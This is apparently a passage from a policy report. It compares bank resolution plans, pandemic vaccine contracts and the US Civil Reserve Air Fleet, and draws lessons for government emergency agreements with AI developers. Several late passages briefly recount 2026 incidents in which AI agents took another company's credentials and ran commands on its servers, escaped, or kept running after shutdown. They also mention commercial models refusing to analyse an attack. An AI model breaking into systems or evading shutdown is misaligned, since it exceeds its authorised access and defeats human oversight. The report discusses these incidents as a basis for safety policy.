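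Having a resolution plan ready should also have given officials leverage over UBS, the only serious buyer, and they did reject some of its conditions outright. But according to the committee, they used the threat of liquidation to press Credit Suisse rather than UBS, and when the price had to rise, it was the state that offered more. A plan gives a negotiator leverage only if the other side believes the negotiator might use it. If officials had had no plan, UBS could perhaps have demanded even more.

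Preparation also left some weaknesses hidden. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reports that FINMA had given the bank full marks for its resolution planning months before the rescue. The marks measured the bank's readiness for resolution but didn't assess whether ministers would choose it.

The Swiss authorities will have fewer choices if UBS fails. The Expert Group pointed out that no other Swiss bank is large enough to buy it, according to finews.asia's *Financial Market Experts Want Finma to Have More Power*. FINMA now expects banks' emergency plans to include more than one option, such as an orderly closure while the bank can still pay its debts. FINMA's *Recovery and resolution* reports that the plan of PostFinance, a much smaller bank, was once again not ready.

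## Vaccine supply agreements in the 2009 and Covid-19 pandemics

The Swiss authorities could set aside their plan for Credit Suisse because a rival bank was available. A government that needs a pandemic vaccine usually has no such alternative, since only a few factories can make one and every other government wants it too. Governments and the World Health Organization (WHO) have tried three kinds of agreement with manufacturers: contracts that took effect in the 2009 influenza pandemic, promises to the WHO for the next influenza pandemic, and contracts signed during Covid-19.

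### Contracts that waited for a pandemic

Manufacturers need four to six months to produce a pandemic vaccine, and they can't start until scientists have isolated the virus. An advance purchase contract reserves part of a factory's output before anyone knows what the virus will be. From 2004, European regulators made these contracts easier by letting companies seek approval for a "mock-up" vaccine, which they tested in advance with a different influenza strain.

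Britain signed two such contracts in July 2007, with GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter. According to Deirdre Hine's official review of the British response, reproduced in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (2023), the contracts entitled Britain to a share of each company's capacity once the WHO declared "Phase 6", its term for a pandemic under way. Ministers could then order between 30 million doses and 132 million, enough for two per person. Most governments had no such contracts. The United States had contracts with four manufacturers, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Swine Flu (H1N1) Pandemic Spreads Huge Vaccine Orders* (2009).

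The trigger was clear, because neither side could dispute a public announcement by the WHO, but it tied British orders to another organisation's timetable. The WHO reported the outbreak on 24 April 2009, and in May both companies were ready to start production, but nobody knew when Phase 6 would come. On 8 May the government's scientific advisers recommended ordering as early as possible. Officials began negotiating a supplementary contract to cover the wait, and were still negotiating when the WHO declared the pandemic on 11 June, 34 days after the advisers' recommendation. The original contracts then took effect, and Britain began vaccinating on 21 October. An order in early May might have allowed vaccination to start some weeks sooner, though all the manufacturers struggled at first because the virus grew poorly.

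The contracts still held fairly well. The parties triggered and largely followed them, and Hine concluded that without them Britain would have run a real risk of not getting enough vaccine. The *H1N1 (Swine flu) Response Review* by the UK Vaccine Industry Group, which represents manufacturers, also credits the contracts with encouraging investment and avoiding complex negotiations "during a period of intense pressure". The group's members had sold the contracts and so had reason to praise them, but the experience of governments without contracts also suggests that they helped buyers. *Vaccine procurement during an influenza pandemic* (2015) argues that rich countries with advance contracts dominated the supply and that the method does not work for developing states. The contracts may therefore have affected who received the vaccine more than how much the world produced.

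Britain ended up with more vaccine than it needed. Ministers ordered enough for two doses per person, and trials showed only in October that one was enough. They also bought 30 million extra doses from GlaxoSmithKline in case of production problems, bringing the order from that company to 90 million. The virus turned out to be fairly mild, and the 2007 contracts had no break clause allowing the government to cancel. Baxter accepted a break clause when the parties amended its contract in 2009, but officials could not get one from GlaxoSmithKline. In April 2010 the company agreed that Britain would take just under 35 million doses. Hine did not blame the ministers, who had in effect bought insurance against a much deadlier virus, but recommended that future contracts allow more flexibility over quantities.

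Britain had also arranged to buy the vaccine before settling who would inject it. Officials and family doctors did not agree on a fee of £5.25 a dose until September, and they failed to reach a national deal on vaccinating young children. Local health bodies then had to negotiate their own deals, which some of Hine's interviewees thought delayed the children's vaccinations. Hine suggested a "sleeping contract" with doctors that would set the price and duties in advance and state what would start and end the programme.

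### Australia's claim on CSL

The American government had a different problem with CSL, an Australian manufacturer. On 29 May 2009 CSL (2009) announced a US order worth $180 million for vaccine it would make at its plant in Parkville, Victoria. Australia ordered 21 million doses the same day, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Committees*.

CSL was obliged to supply Australia first. It moved some production to the Australian order and fell behind on deliveries to the United States. At the end of the year, the US government cut its order from 36 million doses to 14 million (CIDRAP News, *US reduces order for CSL's H1N1 vaccine*, 2010). Australia had planned to begin vaccinating on 30 September, about two weeks before the United States (McGuirk, 2009).

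CSL's delay caused only a small part of the American shortage. The company was originally due to supply 14 percent of the 251 million doses that the United States had ordered from five companies. The main cause, according to CIDRAP News, was low yields at most of the manufacturers. In August officials had already cut their forecast for 15 October from 120 million doses to 45 million, and were looking for more final packaging capacity (Medical Xpress, 2009).

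Still, the case shows how little a contract helps a buyer whose supplier has promised someone else priority. The American contracts let officials reduce the order when the doses came late. This saved money, and demand was already falling by then, but it could not make doses available in October. A lawsuit might have won damages from CSL's American subsidiary, which had signed the contract, but the factory and the people who wanted its output first were in Australia.

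### A promise to the WHO that covered only influenza

In 2011 the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which was meant to put poorer countries in a better position than they had been in during 2009. Under the framework, a worldwide network of laboratories shares influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and manufacturers that receive them sign an agreement with the WHO to provide something in return. The model agreement, WHO's *SMTA 2*, requires vaccine and antiviral makers to choose at least two options from a list. One option is to donate at least 10 percent of their pandemic vaccine to the WHO in "real time", meaning as they produce it, so the WHO would not have to wait until richer customers had received their full orders.

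WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports more than 100 signed agreements and about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production secured for the WHO, or about 110 million of every billion doses. *Message From the Head of the Pip Framework Secretariat* (Huvos, 2026) calls the framework the world's only functioning system of its kind. The framework has worked for sharing viruses and collecting money from companies, but no manufacturer has yet had to hand over the promised vaccine because there has been no influenza pandemic since the framework was adopted in 2011.

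These promises did not apply to Covid-19, which is caused by a coronavirus, because WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* excludes all "non-influenza pathogens". By the end of 2021, about 75 percent of people in wealthy countries had received two doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, while in some of the poorest countries fewer than 2 percent had received one.

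The framework's trigger was narrow in a different way from the one in California's SB 53, which mostly applies only after somebody has been hurt. The framework would have applied before anyone died, but only if the threat was an influenza virus. This was a natural choice because its drafters were responding to bird flu and the 2009 pandemic. An AI agreement written after the incidents of 2026 might similarly cover agents that break into other companies' servers but leave out a model that helps someone make a weapon.

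Replacing "influenza" with "any virus" would not have solved the problem, however. Manufacturers signed the framework in exchange for samples they needed from the WHO's laboratories. Chinese scientists published the coronavirus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so vaccine developers could start work without anything from the WHO. Some of the most successful developers, such as Moderna and BioNTech, did not sell influenza vaccines at the time and had little reason to sign. A broader trigger would have helped only if the right companies had also signed and had received something worth a tenth of their output in return.

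### The EU's contract with AstraZeneca

The European Commission signed its *Advance Purchase Agreement* (2020) with AstraZeneca on 27 August 2020, for a vaccine that Oxford University had developed. The agreement covered 300 million doses at cost price, with an option on 100 million more, and the Commission agreed to pay €336 million towards the initial costs.

AstraZeneca promised to use its "Best Reasonable Efforts" to deliver the doses, not to deliver them outright. The contract defined this as the effort a company of similar size and resources would make, considering both how urgently the world needed a vaccine and the vaccine's safety and efficacy. Three other clauses became important later. AstraZeneca had to use the same efforts to manufacture within the EU, which for that clause alone included the United Kingdom. A competing contract that got in the way excused the company only if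 the Commission, or someone acting for it, had made that contract. AstraZeneca also guaranteed that it had no obligations that conflicted with the agreement.

But Britain already had a claim to doses, because Oxford University and AstraZeneca's British subsidiary had agreed in May 2020 that Britain would get priority delivery of 100 million. The subsidiary completed a contract with the British government in the same week as the EU's contract.

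In January 2021 AstraZeneca announced that it would miss its delivery targets. It delivered 30.2 million of the 120 million doses due in the first quarter, according to Agence Europe's *Court recognises AstraZeneca's violations of advance purchase agreement with European Commission* (2021). CHEManager (2021) puts the number due at 90 million, of which the company still delivered only a third. AstraZeneca also cut its target for the end of June from 300 million doses to 100 million (Cyprus Mail's *AZ says EU loses legal bid for more supplies by end June* (2021)).

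The EU first responded by requiring manufacturers, from the end of January 2021, to get permission before exporting Covid-19 vaccines from its territory. In March, Italy used this rule, with the Commission's agreement, to block about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia. The controls could keep doses in the EU but could not bring in doses from factories in Britain.

### The manufacturers' defence

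AstraZeneca had a serious defence. Vaccines come from living cells, and nobody can reliably predict how much a new production line will yield. Influenza vaccine makers with decades of experience had also fallen behind in 2009. AstraZeneca had agreed to make an effort because it could not guarantee a result. It was also selling at cost, so it had no obvious financial motive to favour one customer. Its chief executive, Pascal Soriot, argued that Britain had signed first and that supplying it first was "fair enough", according to EU Reporter.

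Each side could draw an argument from the wording of the efforts clause. JD Supra's *Best Reasonable Efforts to end a global pandemic* notes that the EU's contract with another manufacturer, CureVac, listed "yield of process" among the factors for judging CureVac's efforts. AstraZeneca could cite this as evidence that the Commission knew yields were uncertain, but the Commission could equally reply that it had left the words out of AstraZeneca's contract. Browne Jacobson's *EU has published a redacted version of its contract* (2021) predicted that AstraZeneca would argue that the guarantee had been true when it signed.

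AstraZeneca's defence was weakest on its use of the factory in Oxford. The Commission argued that the efforts clause might excuse a lack of capacity, but not the diversion of capacity to another customer. In June 2021 a Brussels court largely accepted this argument. The European Commission's *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021) quotes the judge's finding that AstraZeneca had reserved the plant, run by Oxford Biomedica, for Britain, although the EU contract listed it and its yield was twice as high as at the other sites. The judge also found that the company's obligations to Britain conflicted with its guarantee to the EU. The Commission was a party to the case and chose which passages to quote, so AstraZeneca's account helps to balance it. In American Pharmaceutical Review's *AstraZeneca Welcomes Court Ruling on Supply of COVID-19 Vaccine to Europe*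 (2021), the company emphasises that the court gave the EU no priority over other customers and accepted that production difficulties had contributed substantially to the delay.

The findings are compatible. AstraZeneca had bad luck with its yields and then had to decide who would bear the shortage, because it could not fully supply both customers. Its most blameworthy mistake was signing the guarantee in August 2020, when it already knew about Britain's priority.

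### What the court and the settlement achieved

The court ordered AstraZeneca to deliver 50 million doses in three instalments by 27 September, with a penalty of €10 for each late dose. The Commission had asked for 90 million by the end of June.

The order required very little new vaccine because the court counted the more than 40 million doses AstraZeneca had already delivered since the end of March, leaving fewer than 10 million. The company expected to exceed the required total before the end of June, three months ahead of the final deadline. The Commission suggests that AstraZeneca had delivered more in anticipation of the ruling, which is possible, but deliveries would also have risen if the company had solved some of its production problems. The ruling was more useful for the future, because AstraZeneca could no longer maintain that the Oxford plant was off limits to the EU.

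The two sides settled in September 2021. AstraZeneca agreed to deliver the remaining 200 million doses by the end of March 2022 and to reduce the price if it was late again. The EU would therefore receive its full 300 million doses about nine months late, by which time it had bought large quantities of other vaccines. Legal action had confirmed what the contract meant, but only after the worst of the shortage had passed.

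The parties signed this contract more than five months after the WHO had called Covid-19 a pandemic, so it is poor evidence on several questions about advance agreements. It had no trigger to miss and no plan for officials to forget, and the parties already knew what kind of emergency they faced. They also negotiated in a hurry, with a buyer desperate for supplies, which may explain some of the vague wording. A government with years to negotiate might get better terms. But the case is good evidence on what happens when a company makes overlapping promises and then has too little supply to meet them, because that conflict does not depend on when the parties signed.

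### Who decides in the gaps

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what the parties must do in every situation. All real contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and because some things that matter, such as how hard a company tried, are difficult to prove in court. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that the important question is then who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. By default, the owner of the asset that both sides need has this right.

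An example with invented numbers shows how much that right is worth. A company expects its factory to make 14 million doses a month and promises 8 million to country A and 6 million to country B. The yield is lower than expected, so the factory makes only 10 million. Both contracts require "best efforts", and neither covers a shortage.

| Who decides, and how | Country A receives | Country B receives |
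|---|---|---|
| The company shares the loss in proportion | 5.7 million | 4.3 million |
| The company serves A first because A signed first | 8 million | 2 million |
| B, where the factory stands, blocks exports until it has its full order | 4 million | 6 million |

Country A's deliveries vary by a factor of two under the same contract. A court could later decide that one of these outcomes was a breach, but by then people would already have received the doses.

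In 2009 CSL supplied Australia, where its factory was, before other countries. In 2021 AstraZeneca decided how to allocate its doses, then the EU restricted exports, and a court ruled only after both. A government's promise to allow vaccine exports during a pandemic is time-inconsistent, like a promise not to rescue a large bank. The government may be sincere when it makes the promise, but when a pandemic comes it will face voters who want the doses kept at home.

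If an AI developer promised the same engineers to several governments, the country that hosts its staff and data centres would probably get help first, whatever the contracts said. The June 2026 order that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models is a warning to other governments. A government that depends on a foreign developer would be safer with some of the developer's staff and equipment on its own territory.

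### A standby contract that fills some of the gaps

Britain seems to have drawn similar conclusions. In August 2023 it signed a new standby contract for pandemic influenza vaccine with the British arm of Seqirus, which belongs to CSL. UKHSA's *Agreement for the reservation of manufacturing capacity and production and supply* (2023) deals with most of the difficulties of 2009 and 2021:

- The WHO's announcement is no longer the only trigger. Specific criteria for the pandemic phase can also activate the contract, and Britain may ask Seqirus to start production before any declaration.
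- Britain can reduce its order if regulators find that people need fewer doses than expected.
- In every month after an order, Britain must receive at least its reserved share of everything the company ships. If the yield is poor, Seqirus therefore can't make Britain bear the whole shortage.
- If Seqirus sells Britain's doses to someone else, it must hand over any extra money it received for them and pay for further losses.
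- Seqirus had 30 months to become able to make the vaccine in Britain, and the parties agree that a court may order it to do so, instead of only awarding damages.

The guaranteed share is the cleverest of these terms because it settles in advance how to divide an unpredictable amount of vaccine. The requirement to manufacture in Britain may matter even more. The contract excuses Seqirus if a government requisitions the vaccine, provided that the company has used all reasonable legal means to resist. If the factory were abroad, Britain could therefore lose every dose it had reserved. Manufacturing in Britain reduces that risk, because the government most likely to requisition the vaccine is then the one buying it.

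No pandemic has activated these terms yet. They also apply only to influenza, so the contract would not help against another coronavirus. That limit is easier to justify here than in the WHO's framework, because Britain is reserving a factory that makes influenza vaccine.

### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

The WHO's member states have tried to write a broader agreement, the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025. They left the hardest part to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies developed from them. Governments can't sign or ratify the Agreement until the annex is finished (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*,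 2026), and negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. Cullinan reported in November that France's ambassador for global health, Anne-Claire Amprou, was joining the leadership of the talks (*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). After another round that month, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target.

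The draft corrects the framework's narrow scope. A September version, quoted in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), covers any pathogen that could spread continuously among people and cause a pandemic emergency. Negotiators were still considering whether to exclude influenza, presumably because the older framework already covers it. If they exclude it, they will need to make sure that no virus is left out of both agreements.

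A broad definition makes it harder to agree on what companies owe. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports a dispute over whether companies that use the shared material must sign enforceable contracts with the WHO. Developed countries also want to let people use the genetic sequences anonymously. This would probably help scientists start work sooner, but the WHO could not easily ask for a share of a vaccine if it didn't know who had used the data. Developing countries worry that they would give up their samples and sequences without a guarantee of vaccine in return.

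Until countries settle this, the WHO will have a standing claim on manufacturers' output only for influenza. If another coronavirus caused a pandemic before then, the WHO would again have to ask for vaccine after richer governments had started placing orders.

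## The Civil Reserve Air Fleet: airline contracts activated in war and evacuation

US airlines that join the Civil Reserve Air Fleet promise the same aircraft to their ordinary customers and to the Pentagon, much as AstraZeneca promised the same doses to two governments, but the airlines' contracts settle in advance who comes first. When the Pentagon first activated the fleet, in August 1990, the airlines had every aircraft it called for ready within a day.

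### What the airlines pledge and what they receive

Chenoweth's RAND study, *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet and Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm* (1993), traces the fleet to the start of the Korean War, when the military needed airliners quickly and lost time arranging contracts. The government then set up a system in which airlines pledge aircraft, each with four crews. Military reservists do not count towards these crews because the armed forces might call them up for their own aircraft. During an activation, the military decides where the aircraft go, while the airlines continue to fly and maintain them.

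Airlines receive no fee for keeping aircraft on call, according to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office. Instead, they get access to the government's ordinary business. GAO's *Military Airlift* (2013) explains that each pledged aircraft earns points for qualities such as its range and capacity, and the points determine how much of the Pentagon's peacetime flying the airline can get. Members had earned nearly $30 billion from this work since 2001. An airline that does not want to fly its share can let a partner use its points in return for a commission of up to 5 percent. An airline entitled to $100 million of flights could therefore earn $5 million without flying any of them.

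The Pentagon can activate the fleet in three stages, each of which includes the aircraft in the stage below. Chenoweth gives the rules and numbers for 1990:

| Stage | Intended for | Who could activate it | Notice | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | A shortage of military transport | Commander of the Military Airlift Command | 24 hours | 38 |
| II | An airlift emergency without national mobilisation | Secretary of Defense | 24 hours | 187 |
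| III | A national emergency | Secretary of Defense, once the president or Congress had authorised an emergency | 48 hours | 506 |

Since 1992 the head of the US Transportation Command has been able to activate any stage of the fleet with the defence secretary's approval. Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* lists the current notice period as 24 to 72 hours, depending on the stage.

### The Gulf War

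After Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, airlines soon volunteered to carry American troops to the Gulf for pay, but the military came to need more airlift than they offered and activated Stage I on 17 August. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* (1992) reports that the airlines made all 38 aircraft available within 24 hours. GAO's *Military Airlift* (1992) counts 41 aircraft, probably because it used a later list of pledges.

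By January 1991, 94 civilian aircraft were supporting the operation, 56 of them provided voluntarily. On 17 January, minutes after the bombing of Iraq began, the defence secretary activated Stage II, at first for cargo aircraft only. This covered 18 more cargo aircraft but added only 10 to the operation, because airlines had already volunteered the other eight. In March the military called up about half the passenger aircraft in Stage II to bring troops home. By the time the activation ended in May, the airlines had completed more than 96 percent of their 5,311 missions. They had carried roughly two thirds of the passengers and a quarter of the cargo that went by air. The government paid them about $1.5 billion. Air Force officials estimated that buying military aircraft to do the same work would have cost $15 billion to $50 billion.

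Planners had designed the fleet to reinforce Europe, and the Gulf was twice as far away. Existing agreements to borrow other countries' airliners did not cover the operation. Officials also could not call on specially equipped medical evacuation aircraft, because these belonged only to Stage III. Ground crews sometimes stacked cargo in the wrong shape because they did not know which type of aircraft was coming. Cargo airlines, which earned nothing from an aircraft on the ground, complained that theirs often sat for five to seven hours between flights. One of the airlines considered two or three hours normal.

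### Later activations, and 2026

Officials activate the fleet only when airlines do not volunteer enough aircraft to meet demand. During the war in Afghanistan in 2002, officials acknowledged that demand had reached the equivalent of a Stage I activation, but airlines volunteered enough aircraft to avoid activation. For the invasion of Iraq, the Pentagon activated only the passenger part of Stage I, from February to June 2003. Airlines had pledged 47 passenger aircraft to that stage in October 2002.

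The third activation came on 22 August 2021, during the evacuation from Afghanistan. The Department of Defense (2021) called for 18 aircraft: four from United, three each from American, Atlas, Delta and Omni, and two from Hawaiian. They carried evacuees onward from safer places rather than flying into Kabul. The War Zone's *What The Civil Reserve Air Fleet Is And Why It's Been Activated* puts the whole fleet at 450 aircraft that month, so the activation used 4 percent of it. The Gulf War activation is better evidence of whether airlines keep their promises, because it required much more of them and government auditors examined it in detail.

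The war with Iran put pressure on military transport in 2026, but there is no public sign that the Pentagon activated the fleet. It called up part-time military crews instead, and General Dan Caine praised those who had "stepped right out of their civilian jobs" (Breaking Defense, 2026). If some of those jobs were at airlines, the call-up would have reduced the number of civilian pilots available. The Transportation Command also told Senator Elizabeth Warren that nobody had asked it to evacuate private American citizens from the Middle East, according to CNBC's *Warren* (2026). In April the White House considered lending money to the bankrupt Spirit Airlines and using its spare aircraft to carry troops (Mediaite's *White House Reportedly Considers Using Spirit Airlines To Transport Troops*, relaying CBS News). The fleet's advance contracts are meant to make new wartime deals like this unnecessary.

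### Whether the contracts changed what airlines did

The Gulf War activation clearly passes the first two tests of whether an agreement held, since officials triggered it and the airlines largely did what they had promised. Whether it passes the third test is less clear, because some airlines volunteered. A recession and fear of the war had reduced demand for air travel, so some charter airlines were glad of the work and would have flown without any obligation.

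The best evidence that the contracts mattered comes from airlines that supplied aircraft they needed for their own business. Scheduled passenger airlines told GAO that they had no aircraft to spare at Thanksgiving and Christmas but honoured their pledges anyway. A parcel company leased extra aircraft to serve its usual customers while its own flew for the military. The contracts also led some airlines to volunteer more than they had to, in the hope of avoiding Stage II.

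The airlines resisted a larger activation. When the military asked in late November or early December for their views on activating Stage II, they wanted it delayed because it would hurt their Christmas business. Some of the officials Chenoweth interviewed thought this lobbying might have worked. The military denied it, saying it did not need the aircraft until January. Cargo was piling up at airfields in both months, which gives the suspicion some support, but the backlog was partly due to bad weather and crowded airports, which more aircraft would not have fixed.

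### Why the airlines complied

The effect of government insurance is the best documented, because for a short time the airlines had to fly without it. Ordinary policies generally exclude war zones, and a new large airliner cost more than $100 million to replace. The Department of Transportation started its war-risk insurance on 10 August 1990, but at first it approved aircraft individually and could ask for up to three commercial price quotes for each one. The insurance also excluded the domestic part of a journey until Congress added it in late 1992. The Air Force's promise to cover other losses took effect only on 17 August 1990, the day of the activation. Before then, some airlines reduced the number of aircraft they volunteered. This account comes from the airlines, which wanted better insurance, but two separate inquiries accepted it.

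The effect of payment is harder to isolate because every member is eligible for it. In 2002 one cargo airline held 41 percent of the cargo points but received about 4 percent of the peacetime cargo business, since the military preferred Boeing 747s and the airline had none. Some airlines in this position said they might leave. But an airline can threaten to leave without intending to, and in 2013 all the airlines GAO interviewed planned to stay for the time being, though some would reconsider if their revenue fell too far.

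A less successful scheme suggests that continuing payment works better than a large sum in advance. In the 1980s the Air Force began paying airlines to strengthen passenger aircraft so that they could carry military cargo, at a total cost of about $600 million. Airlines had to make these aircraft available only in a national emergency, so the Air Force could not demand them for the Gulf War. Pan American owned 18 of the 23 that remained when it declared bankruptcy in January 1991, and 13 of those later went to leasing companies outside the fleet. Peacetime business is a safer incentive because the government can stop giving it to an airline that withdraws its aircraft.

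Payment did not cover everything the airlines lost in the Gulf War. They claimed $99.1 million for extra costs such as delays and hazardous-duty pay. The military accepted many kinds of claim but refused to pay for lost market share. Two cargo airlines reported that their former customers had to sign long-term contracts with foreign competitors and so could not return straight after the war. None of the airlines could put a figure on such losses, because the recession was also costing them business. The government has since reduced one of the risks through a redesign that, according to Air Mobility Command, guarantees activated aircraft at least 12 hours of use a day.

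Graded activation probably made the losses easier to accept. Stage I takes only a few aircraft from any one airline, so none falls far behind its rivals, and officials can activate just the cargo or passenger part. Britain's 2007 vaccine contracts, by contrast, had a single trigger, with no smaller step available while the WHO was deciding. The Pentagon has never used Stage III, which would seriously disrupt the airlines' own schedules, so their compliance with small requests is weak evidence of how they would respond to a very large one. In November 2026 the Air Force's head of mobility warned that manufacturers were building too few large airliners, which could make the fleet less dependable (Aviation Week's *USAF*).

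Routine work with the military must have helped too, though nobody has measured by how much. Member airlines flew more than 95 percent of the Pentagon's ordinary passenger traffic in 1990, so both sides knew whom to call. The military sent the activation order over a commercial network that airlines used every day, so the order did not depend on special emergency equipment like the lines that failed at Fukushima.

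The claim that airlines complied because the task was familiar is also an inference, but problems with unfamiliar work support it. Some airlines had no experience with hazardous cargo, and their flights ran into delays. The military also removed the seats from some passenger aircraft and laid plywood on the floor to carry cargo. Crews had to spend hours loading these aircraft by hand, and the military soon gave up the idea.

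### What an AI agreement could copy

The airline arrangement suits the parts of an AI emergency in which the government needs a developer's help. A developer could pledge a team of engineers for each shift, excluding anyone already promised to another government. It could also reserve computing capacity and a suitable model for investigators. Such a model would have been useful to Hugging Face in July 2026, when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on its servers.

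In return, the government could give developers AI contracts in proportion to what they pledge. This might not be enough for a company that earns most of its money from private customers. Developers would also want protection against losing the contracts over an unrelated dispute, as Anthropic lost Pentagon business. The air fleet's graded stages would be easier to copy. Officials might call in a few engineers at the first stage, use the reserved computing capacity at the second, and restrict a model only at the third. They would probably use the first stage often enough for both sides to become good at it.

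An indemnity for precautionary shutdowns could do for developers what war-risk insurance did for airlines. It would cover part of the cost of stopping a model, whereas the liability protection the federal task force proposed in November concerns cybersecurity incidents. In an example with invented numbers, an alarm suggests that an agent has escaped, and shutting the model down for a weekend would cost the developer $30 million. If the alarm is real and the developer does nothing, the harm would be $1 billion, of which the developer would pay $100 million.

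If a shutdown costs $30 million and a real emergency would cause $1 billion in harm, shutting down is worthwhile for society when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 3 percent. The developer would bear only $100 million of the harm, so it will stop only if the chance exceeds 30 percent. If the government covers 90 percent of the shutdown cost, the developer pays $3 million and its threshold falls to 3 percent. A developer should therefore bear the same share of the shutdown cost as it would of the harm. If the government covered the whole cost, the developer would have no financial reason to check for a false alarm before stopping.

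The indemnity would need stricter conditions than the airlines' insurance because a developer, unlike the airlines in the Gulf War, may have caused the emergency by ignoring earlier warnings. The government should not pay for damage done by the model itself, and it could reduce the indemnity if investigators found that the developer had been careless.

### Supplying a service and stopping one

An activated airline provides more of its usual service and earns money for each flight, while a developer that stops its model loses revenue and may lose customers to a competitor. An indemnity could cover the developer's refunds, but the loss of customers who never come back would be as hard to price as it was for the airlines.

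The Pentagon also has many airlines to choose from. Air Mobility Command lets an airline refuse a mission it considers too risky. This is tolerable because another airline or a military aircraft may be able to fly the mission. If an AI developer refuses to stop a model on its own computers, officials cannot turn to another company, so a similar right of refusal would defeat the agreement.

An airline's compliance is easy to check, because the aircraft is either at the airfield or not. But a developer can sincerely report that it has stopped every copy of a model and be wrong, as OpenAI was in July. The 24 hours' notice that airlines get would also be too long for developers, since OpenAI's agents took only about a day to get from finding Hugging Face's credentials to running commands on its servers.

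Airlines stay in practice by running their normal flights, but an AI developer has no commercial reason to practise switching off a model that customers are paying for. So an agreement would have to require regular shutdown drills, and the government might have to pay for them.
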